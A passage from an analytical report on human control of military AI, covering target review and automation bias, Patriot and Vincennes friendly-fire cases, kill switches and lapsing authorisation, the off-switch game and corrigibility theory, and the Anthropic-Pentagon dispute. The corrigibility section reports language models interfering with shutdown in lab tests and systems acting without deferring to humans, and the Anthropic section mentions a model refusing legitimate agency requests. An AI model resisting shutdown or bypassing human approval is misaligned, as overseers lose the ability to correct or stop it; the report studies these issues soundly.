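Petrov had several minutes to consider one alarm, whereas a targeting officer may have hundreds of nominations to review in a day. Five officers working ten hours each have 180,000 seconds between them. The table shows what could happen if software triples the number of nominations and the staff stays the same. It assumes that 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and that officers catch fewer errors when they have less time.

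| | 1,200 nominations | 3,600 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 150 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Wrong nominations | 120 | 360 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 30% |
| Errors that pass | 24 | 252 |

Nominations triple, but the errors that pass increase more than tenfold. If the officers approve every correct nomination, the share of wrong targets on the approved list rises from about 2 to 7 per cent. The catch rates are invented, and the real effect of haste will depend on how hard the errors are to see.

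Hiring ten more officers would restore the original 150 seconds, but 72 errors would still pass because there would be three times as many to catch. To get back to 24, either the officers would have to catch 93 per cent of the errors or engineers would have to reduce the software's error rate from 10 to 3.3 per cent.

Real wars have already reached this volume. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of their war with Iran. Spending 150 seconds on each would take about 42 hours of officers' time a day, which two large armed forces could easily provide. Hehir, who campaigns for limits on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, also cites a reported American aim of 1,000 strikes in an hour. At 150 seconds each, that would require at least 42 officers working simultaneously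 without a break, and would leave little time to notice that an earlier strike had changed the situation.

Armed forces can therefore make more time for review, but they may prefer to use AI to reduce staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the targeting software Maven with only 20 people and performed comparably to a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the eliminated work was presumably routine, but a smaller staff also has fewer people who might recognise a mistake.

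### The dispute over Israeli target reviews

The best-known claim that human review became a formality comes from Yuval Abraham's report on Lavender. In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one of his sources said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person Lavender had marked was male. Early in the war, the army reportedly did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone.

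The list contained as many as 37,000 people at one point, and Israeli intelligence knew about the 10 per cent error rate, according to the account relayed by Fortune (2024). Five officers working ten hours a day could review 37,000 names in about four days at 20 seconds per name, but would need about a month at 150 seconds per name. Checking only that a target was male would not catch any man whom the software had wrongly marked as a militant.

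The Israeli military rejected this account. It said Lavender was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", in a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the military also said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

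Both sides could be partly right, because the military described what its rules require and Abraham's sources described what they said officers did. The sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, believe the claim about reviews lasting only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, longer reviews would have made less difference, because an officer could have followed the rules and still approved a target on weak evidence.

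If the reviews were as short as the sources claimed, automation bias is only one possible explanation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, also suggests fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file could help settle the dispute, but none appear to be public.

### Experiments on automation bias

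Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries saw partly hidden pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participants could change theirs.

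People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after receiving advice from it. The chance rose to 25 per cent among those who knew a little more, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the strongest background. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. The percentages measure how much people relied on the advice, and changing an answer was sometimes the right decision.

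In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the correct answer from the picture.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
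| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets also paid more attention to how well their adviser had been tested. Across all rounds, they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when its testing was unfinished, while the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' own training may explain their better results, but the experiment can't prove it, because cadets differ from other young people in many ways and people's familiarity with AI changed in the three years between the two surveys.

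The figures for rejecting correct advice may overstate how much people distrust AI. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds would produce about 524 trials with AI advice. The study analysed 516, close to that total, so it probably counted many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to change the answer. Kahn and colleagues caution that people who kept their answers may have been confident in them, without distrusting the AI.

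These tests were also short and involved no danger or fatigue, and the AI was wrong about half the time. Officers may check less carefully when software is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

More accurate software may still be worth having. If accuracy rose from 90 to 99 per cent, 3,600 nominations would contain 36 errors. Even officers who caught none would let through far fewer than the 252 in the earlier example. But the remaining errors could be the strangest ones, in situations that neither the engineers nor the officers had prepared for.

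### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default.

The Patriot batteries had been prepared for heavy missile attacks, but friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a very low rate of mistakes could therefore be deadly. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets, almost half the number of real ones. The board also found that the system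 for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and that crews had been trained to trust Patriot's software.

On the night of 22 March, a battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an Iraqi missile designed to home in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. A British report quoted by The Register (2004) blamed a failure of the aircraft's identification system. It also described the American troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

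Commanders then added a human check, but it failed less than two weeks later. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, explains the failure in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot stayed in automatic mode, but crews kept their launchers on standby so that someone would have to look again before the system could fire. On 2 April, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a possible shot. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

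The officer had approved a shot without knowing it. A better design would have made "get ready" and "fire" two separate decisions. Such a design change is hard to make in the middle of a war, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force fields a system. An army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew had done what the army trained it to do.

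That training had been narrow. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied. Hawley adds that the army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War. He had warned about the dangers of automatic mode in a 1992 paper.

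As a remedy, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, but Hawley doubts that this would be enough, because people are bad at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening within seconds. A general described the task to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces such accidents further back, to how armed forces buy and develop software. In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise when its computer ran too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the system running for so long. An Iraqi missile then got through and killed 28 American soldiers. An officer in the loop could not have corrected the timing error by watching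 the screen more closely.

### How the Vincennes crew misread correct data

The US Army's arrangements for Patriot encouraged trust in the machine, but the navy gave more weight to human decisions with Aegis, an air-defence system with similar automatic functions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a comparison published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how several sailors help to identify each aircraft. They can do this manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A navy training document from 1991 also warned crews that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction.

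The USS *Vincennes*' downing of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 shows the limits of the navy's approach. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by civilian and military aircraft. The plane was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data from Aegis and concluded that it was flying at a fighter's speed and descending towards the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

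Admiral William Crowe, then America's most senior military officer, said that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the plane was not joining the attack (from Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The captain was making the decision himself, and the correct altitude was available a few steps away, but he depended on what his crew told him. They were under severe stress and expected an attack, so they interpreted new information to fit that expectation.

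Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita go further and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. That probably overstates what the system did. Aegis had the correct altitude and speed, but the crew was responsible for deciding what kind of aircraft it was. The displays made this harder because they gave altitude as a number and did not directly show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that, after the investigation, the Pentagon announced it would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

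A rule that allowed the ship to fire only at fast, descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655, because the underlying data were correct. But the same rule could have let through a real attacker that approached slowly or climbed first. The case is a reason to check people as well as machines. Software could have warned the captain that the report of a descent contradicted the altitude data, and left the decision to him.

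### When a person is too slow

In missile defence, requiring a person to approve each shot can mean launching too late to intercept the target. Suppose a ballistic missile approaches at 1,500 metres a second, the battery recognises it 90 kilometres away, and the interceptor must launch before the missile comes within 30 kilometres. An officer could probably approve one shot in the 40 seconds available, but if eight missiles arrived together, the officer would have only five seconds for each.

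Hawley, despite his doubts about automation, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force required specific authorisation for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. He considers that impractical against ballistic missiles and says it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles at the defended areas, so the delay did no harm.

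If an officer is distracted and does nothing, a battery with that officer in the loop holds fire, while a battery with that officer on the loop shoots. With an officer on the loop, the most important human decision therefore comes earlier, when a commander decides whether to switch on automatic mode, against which targets, and for how long. The commander can take an hour to decide, consult the air force, and close part of the sky to friendly aircraft.

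This works best where few harmless objects resemble a threat. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat, thinks they may work at high altitude, over the open ocean or in structured airspace. The Patriot cases show that the sky can also be crowded and confusing. The software had not selected the F/A-18 as its target, so limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles did not protect the pilot. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would have reduced the danger without requiring anyone to react faster.

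When an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, its pilot keeps both hands off the control stick during the catapult launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) uses this example to argue that placing a person in front of a machine does not in itself make it safe. The example applies only partly to air defence, which is as fast as a catapult launch but much less predictable. Every launch follows much the same pattern, and no enemy is trying to deceive the flight computer.

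### The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine

The American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter anticipates wider use of AI that acts under human monitoring. It also says that faster wars and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

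When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so the two do not directly contradict each other. But the official's assurance then covers today's systems and does not rule out a different arrangement later.

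The doctrine warns of automation bias and tells the armed forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It also notes that AI can process intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity. Officers would therefore have to supervise a system whose work they cannot fully follow, a task Hawley found so difficult with Patriot.

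Much also depends on which decisions count as "critical", a term the official's statement does not define. Launching a missile surely qualifies, but reserving an interceptor battery may not. In the earlier example of the false track, the reservation was enough to turn a doubtful radar reading into a "confirmed threat". If an AI agent makes such a reservation while an officer monitors dozens of others, the person who later approves the shot may see the confirmation but not the original doubt.

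## Kill switches and other ways to stop a deployed system

Officers who have approved the wrong action, or delegated it to software in advance, may still be able to stop it once the system is running. A kill switch is any means of doing this, either a command sent by an operator or a limit built in beforehand by engineers. Sometimes neither works. On 13 September 2009, US Air Force operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper over northern Afghanistan, and a fighter had to shoot the drone down before it left Afghan airspace.

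### Abort commands

An abort command orders a weapon to break off its attack. It fails if the crew doesn't notice the mistake and react in time, or if the enemy jams the link that carries the order. The weapon also has to check a secret code before accepting the command, because otherwise an enemy could send it. American test missiles carry a receiver that lets safety officers destroy them in flight, but nuclear missiles on alert do not. The usual explanation is that an enemy who obtained the codes could disable an entire strike.

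An order to stop a large force has to reach every weapon. If it works on 99 per cent of 2,000 drones, about 20 will keep operating.

Staff can stop an AI agent on a headquarters network by cutting its access to other programs. But the agent may already have sent orders, scheduled tasks for later or passed work to other agents, and these can continue without it. To stop these too, staff need a record of everything the agent started.

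### Limits that need no link

A geographic limit, or geofence, makes a weapon turn back or disarm when its calculated position reaches a boundary. It fails when that position is wrong, and false satellite-navigation signals can shift a drone's calculated position by many kilometres. It also doesn't stop the weapon from attacking a civilian van inside the boundary.

A time limit depends only on a clock, which is harder for an enemy to spoof. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them ceased to control them. A time limit also restricts how far a weapon can travel. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and shuts down after 30 minutes can't get more than 50 kilometres away in still air, even if its navigation fails. But the limit is fixed at launch, so the drone will keep attacking if a ceasefire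 begins ten minutes into the flight.

Many reusable drones return to a set point if they receive nothing from their operator for a certain time, but this can fail too. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link, did not turn back because of a software fault, and flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. An enemy may also exploit the return. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that his side had jammed its link and then used false navigation signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence is inconclusive.

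Returning makes less sense for a drone that carries a live warhead and was never meant to land. Its designers usually have to choose between letting it crash and letting it attack.

### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

Landmines are subject to the most precise rules of any weapon that cannot be called back once deployed. The landmine protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as amended in 1996, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. These mines must have a self-destruct mechanism, and no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. They must also deactivate themselves by using up a part they cannot work without, such as the battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

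In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain after a month, but at most 10 could still work after four months. If 1,000 remain, self-deactivation has to disable 99 per cent of them.

Self-destruction can fail more often in war than in tests. The Israeli M85, a bomblet that artillery shells scatter, has a self-destruct fuse, and its advertised failure rate was around 1 per cent. Researchers who examined strike sites after the 2006 war in Lebanon estimated a rate of about 10 per cent. A drone that self-destructs over a town can also kill people below.

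A drone needs to stop within seconds or minutes, so the protocol's deadlines would be no use for it. But the requirement for a backup that works differently from the main mechanism would still be useful. For example, if a drone's geofence and return flight both depend on satellite navigation, one false signal could defeat both stop mechanisms.

### Authorisation that lapses

Jamming is a central problem for any stop command, because the enemy is most likely to attack the communication link when a commander most needs it. Engineers can get around this by designing the weapon to stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Jamming then can't prevent a stop, but it can make the mission fail by blocking that permission.

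If each attempt to renew permission gets through 60 per cent of the time, a drone that needs three renewals during a one-hour mission has a 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, chance of receiving all of them. The table shows how long the drone could keep flying after its commander decides to withhold the next renewal, if renewals are evenly spaced.

| Renewals required | Missions that finish | Longest flight after the commander decides to stop it |
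|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 minutes |
| 1 | 60% | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 36% | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 22% | 15 minutes |

Commanders will want fewer renewals, especially if their units earn equipment through confirmed hits. Going from three renewals to none would more than quadruple the number of completed missions, and the extra 45 minutes without control would not appear in any score.

The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but jamming often lasts, so a drone that misses one renewal will probably miss the next. In the extreme case, where a jammer blocks either every message or none, 60 per cent of missions finish whether the drone needs one renewal or three.

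Allowing several attempts at each renewal also helps. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, and 82 per cent of missions that need three renewals would finish. The drone would have to keep flying while it waited for the later attempts, so its commander could not stop it as quickly.

### Perimeter and the case for carrying on

All these limits are fail-safe, meaning that the system stops when it loses contact. A fail-deadly system goes on to use force. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation.

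David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which relies partly on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, describes how the Soviet Perimeter system worked. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. If contact with the General Staff then failed and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. As these flew across the country, they would transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but did not build it. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but little is publicly known about its current form.

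Yarynich argued that the system made war less likely, because a leader who receives a doubtful warning has less reason to launch at once if retaliation is certain even after his death. But the system treats lost contact as partial evidence of an attack, and contact can fail for other reasons. The sensors and the officers were there to keep such a failure from being mistaken for an attack.

Small drones that keep attacking after losing their link are also fail-deadly, usually without a comparable second check. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a Ukrainian developer's June 2026 claim that ten drones that had lost communications used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers.

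The following month, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its wreckage contained an Nvidia computer and cameras but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then picked a specific target, probably propane tanks. Both accounts could be true if the operators set the destination before launch. Without an antenna, the drone could not have received an abort command, so only a limit already built into it could have stopped it.

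### The off-switch game

Even with a working link, software that weighs pros and cons may have a reason not to wait for permission. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, models this problem with a robot that can act, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and let the human decide. The human knows whether the action is good, but the robot is unsure.

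Let *U* be the action's value to the human. Acting has an expected value of E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. A reliable human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so deferring to the human is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than the value of either acting or switching off.

Suppose a strike is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2:

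- Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human stops the bad strike.
- If waiting for an answer costs 5, deferring is worth only 3, and the system acts.

Asking the human avoids an expected harm of 4 (the 20 per cent chance of a bad strike multiplied by its harm of 20). The system will therefore act without asking if the delay would do more than 4 in harm, as it easily could during a missile attack.

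Deferring to a human is worth less if the human is unreliable. The rushed officers in the earlier example caught only 30 per cent of wrong targets. If the human here approves every good strike but catches bad ones at that rate, deferring is worth 5.2, and the system will act without deferring if the delay reduces that value by more than 1.2.

Overconfidence has the same effect and is more dangerous. A system as overconfident as the Air Force's missile-recognition program, with 90 per cent confidence, would calculate a value of 7 for acting and 9 for deferring. If delay reduced the value of deferring by 3, the system would act. At the true rate of 25 per cent, acting would lose an average of 12.5, while deferring would lose 0.5, including the loss from delay. Ryan Carey made a related criticism in 2018, showing that a robot's incentive to obey can disappear if its designers have misspecified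 its beliefs or goals.

A target-lock program doesn't make this calculation, because it has no model of its operator. The engineers and officers who decide whether a weapon should wait for approval make it instead, at least roughly. They can also require the software to always wait, regardless of the delay. This rule is simple to enforce in a drone with a fixed program, but harder in an AI agent that plans its own steps and might find a way around it.

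### A system that accepts correction

Nate Soares and colleagues examined that harder case in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals give it a reason to resist, because a system that is off can't finish its mission. They also want such a system to avoid deceiving its programmers, repair its safety mechanisms or at least report that they are broken, and ensure that any systems it creates accept correction too.

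Rewarding a system for shutting down can give it a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose finishing a mission is worth 10. If shutdown is worth 0, the system gains by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Designers could set the two values equal, an approach called utility indifference. The system would then have no reason to cause or prevent a shutdown, but it would also have no reason to spend effort repairing a broken shutdown receiver. Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements.

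In laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, occasionally despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The practical answer for military planners is to put the shutdown control outside the model's reach, for example with a separate switch that lets an officer cut an agent's network access without its cooperation.

### When stopping is dangerous

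A system that stops can endanger the people around it. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running software from the American company Anduril had failed during a US Navy exercise off California that May. The boats rejected their commands and automatically idled as a safety measure, which left them adrift and a potential hazard to other vessels. Reuters described another accident off California in July, when one drone boat stalled and a second ran into its side and over its deck while officials were trying to fix the software fault.

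Fail-safe designs usually make a vehicle stop, as the idling boats did. That is safe for a lorry on an empty test track, but a boat that stops in a formation becomes an obstacle. Designers therefore need to choose a safe state for each part of a mission. A drone boat might hold its position and broadcast a warning when other vessels are near, or move slowly out of the formation.

The choice is harder for air defence. In 1991, a clock error in a Patriot battery let an Iraqi missile through. The crew could have cleared the error by restarting the computer, which took about a minute. In a minute, a missile travelling at 1,500 metres a second covers 90 kilometres, the whole distance from first detection to the base in the earlier example. A commander who suspects that a battery is misidentifying friendly aircraft faces the same problem on a larger scale, because switching the battery off protects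 the aircraft but exposes the base.

A partial stop can keep some of the base's defenses working. The commander could forbid the battery to fire at anything that flies like an aircraft but let it keep firing at ballistic missiles. A second battery could also cover the base while the first restarts. Both measures need preparation, because a crew can't design a partial stop during an attack.

### Circuit breakers

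Stock exchanges have an automatic way to stop many systems at once. After the crash of October 1987, American regulators and exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices fall too far. Under current rules, trading pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, and ends for the day at 20 per cent. After the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators and exchanges added limits for individual shares.

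The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an American army officer and two academics, proposes a treaty that would define an escalation metric based on factors such as the increase in combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons. If the metric rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on every side would pause or reduce offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

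The proposal acknowledges that no central authority could impose such a pause on both armies. The opponents would therefore have to agree on several things before any fighting:

- Both sides need a measure that they can calculate from their own data and that gives similar results.
- Each needs convincing evidence that the other has really paused.
- The rules have to separate offensive fire from defence, so that an interceptor can still shoot down a missile already on its way.
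- Both need to know when and how the pause ends.

The proposal cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for this kind of cooperation. The comparison is only partly useful, because inspectors can count and destroy chemical stocks, while an army could change a software setting soon after the inspectors leave.

An aggressor could also exploit the pause, for example by seizing an island with a force too small to trigger the breaker and then relying on the breaker to hold back the counterattack. To address this, the proposal would include subtler forms of aggression in the metric and let defenders respond in proportion. It also accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats to prevent a wider war, a tradeoff that a government expecting to be the defender may reject.

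A pause that triggers at a known threshold can speed up the fighting. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall in share prices and closed the market after 7 per cent. Many investors hurried to sell before the halt, the market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the circuit breaker. Commanders who saw a pause approaching might similarly launch their remaining missiles before it began.

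One side could install a breaker without a treaty. In the earlier model, an exchange began with 10 drones and grew by 20 per cent with each response, and the responses came ten seconds apart. Suppose one country's software stops all automatic counterattacks once more than 20 drones attack, and both sides count accurately. The fourth response, after 40 seconds, consists of about 21 drones. The country defends itself against them but sends none back without a human order, so an opponent whose software only responds to attacks has nothing to respond to. An opponent that planned the attack would continue, so the breaker protects against accidental escalation but slows the country's reply to a deliberate assault.

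### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A stop mechanism also raises the question of who may use it. In early 2026 the Pentagon came to fear that Anthropic could disable a system during a war. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national-security customers, since March 2025. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

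In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were too unreliable to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and would help it switch to another supplier if necessary.

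The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. In a Pentagon memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations. He later said that Anthropic had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

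A report about another company gives this concern some support. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022, and that troops lost communications as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Whether or not it was accurate, a commander whose drones or planners depend on a private service has to consider that the company might cut it off.

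The evidence in court did not show that Anthropic had a kill switch. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic can't see the prompts either. The usage restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before use. On 27 August the judge ruled largely for Anthropic and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

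In a separate case under a different law, an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design the model to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority did not question Anthropic's good intentions, but said the definition of a supply-chain risk depends on a company's actions rather than its motives.

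The two rulings concern different kinds of control, because a company that cannot switch off a deployed model may still influence what the next version will refuse to do. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The district court found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously. Testing before deployment should reveal many refusals, but it may miss one that appears only in an unusual crisis.

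Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) sees the greater danger in the Pentagon's position, arguing that its rejection of Anthropic's limits showed it was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on new weapons. The Pentagon replies that elected leaders and the law should set those limits. Both sides can agree that a supplier should not halt an operation by surprise and still disagree about whether it may refuse in advance to supply a model for a particular use.

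The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

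### The memorandum's limits on suppliers

President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The grammar leaves it unclear whether approval could permit a supplier to disable a system or only to modify it. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the exception for prior approval to all of these actions.

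Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, interprets this requirement as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

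The clause concerns what a supplier can do, so a promise never to interfere might not satisfy it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn them off. Agencies could meet the requirement more easily by running models on machines they control, which the Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic already seems to have allowed.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". The government can therefore keep a kill switch that it denies to the supplier. But the definition sets no time limit for stopping a system, and it doesn't cover what should happen when the enemy jams the link.

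Excluding the supplier can delay a shutdown, because the company that trained a model may be the first to discover a dangerous fault in it, perhaps through another customer. Suppose the company learns on a Friday night that a planning model sometimes removes the exercise label from simulated attacks. Under the memorandum, it would have to persuade an official to have the model switched off. A contract could require the company to report such a fault within an hour and name a duty officer with the authority to suspend the model. The officer would need to know which headquarters were using the model and what they would lose if it stopped.

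## Testing, national rules and agreements between rivals

An officer with the authority to suspend a faulty model can do so only after somebody has found the fault. Armed forces test their systems to find such faults before deployment. National rules set how much testing a weapon needs and who may waive it, and agreements between rivals could limit the harm from faults that testing misses.

### What a clean test record proves

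Suppose testers present an interceptor battery with *n* friendly aircraft, and it fires at none of them. If the battery has a chance *p* of firing at each aircraft, and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

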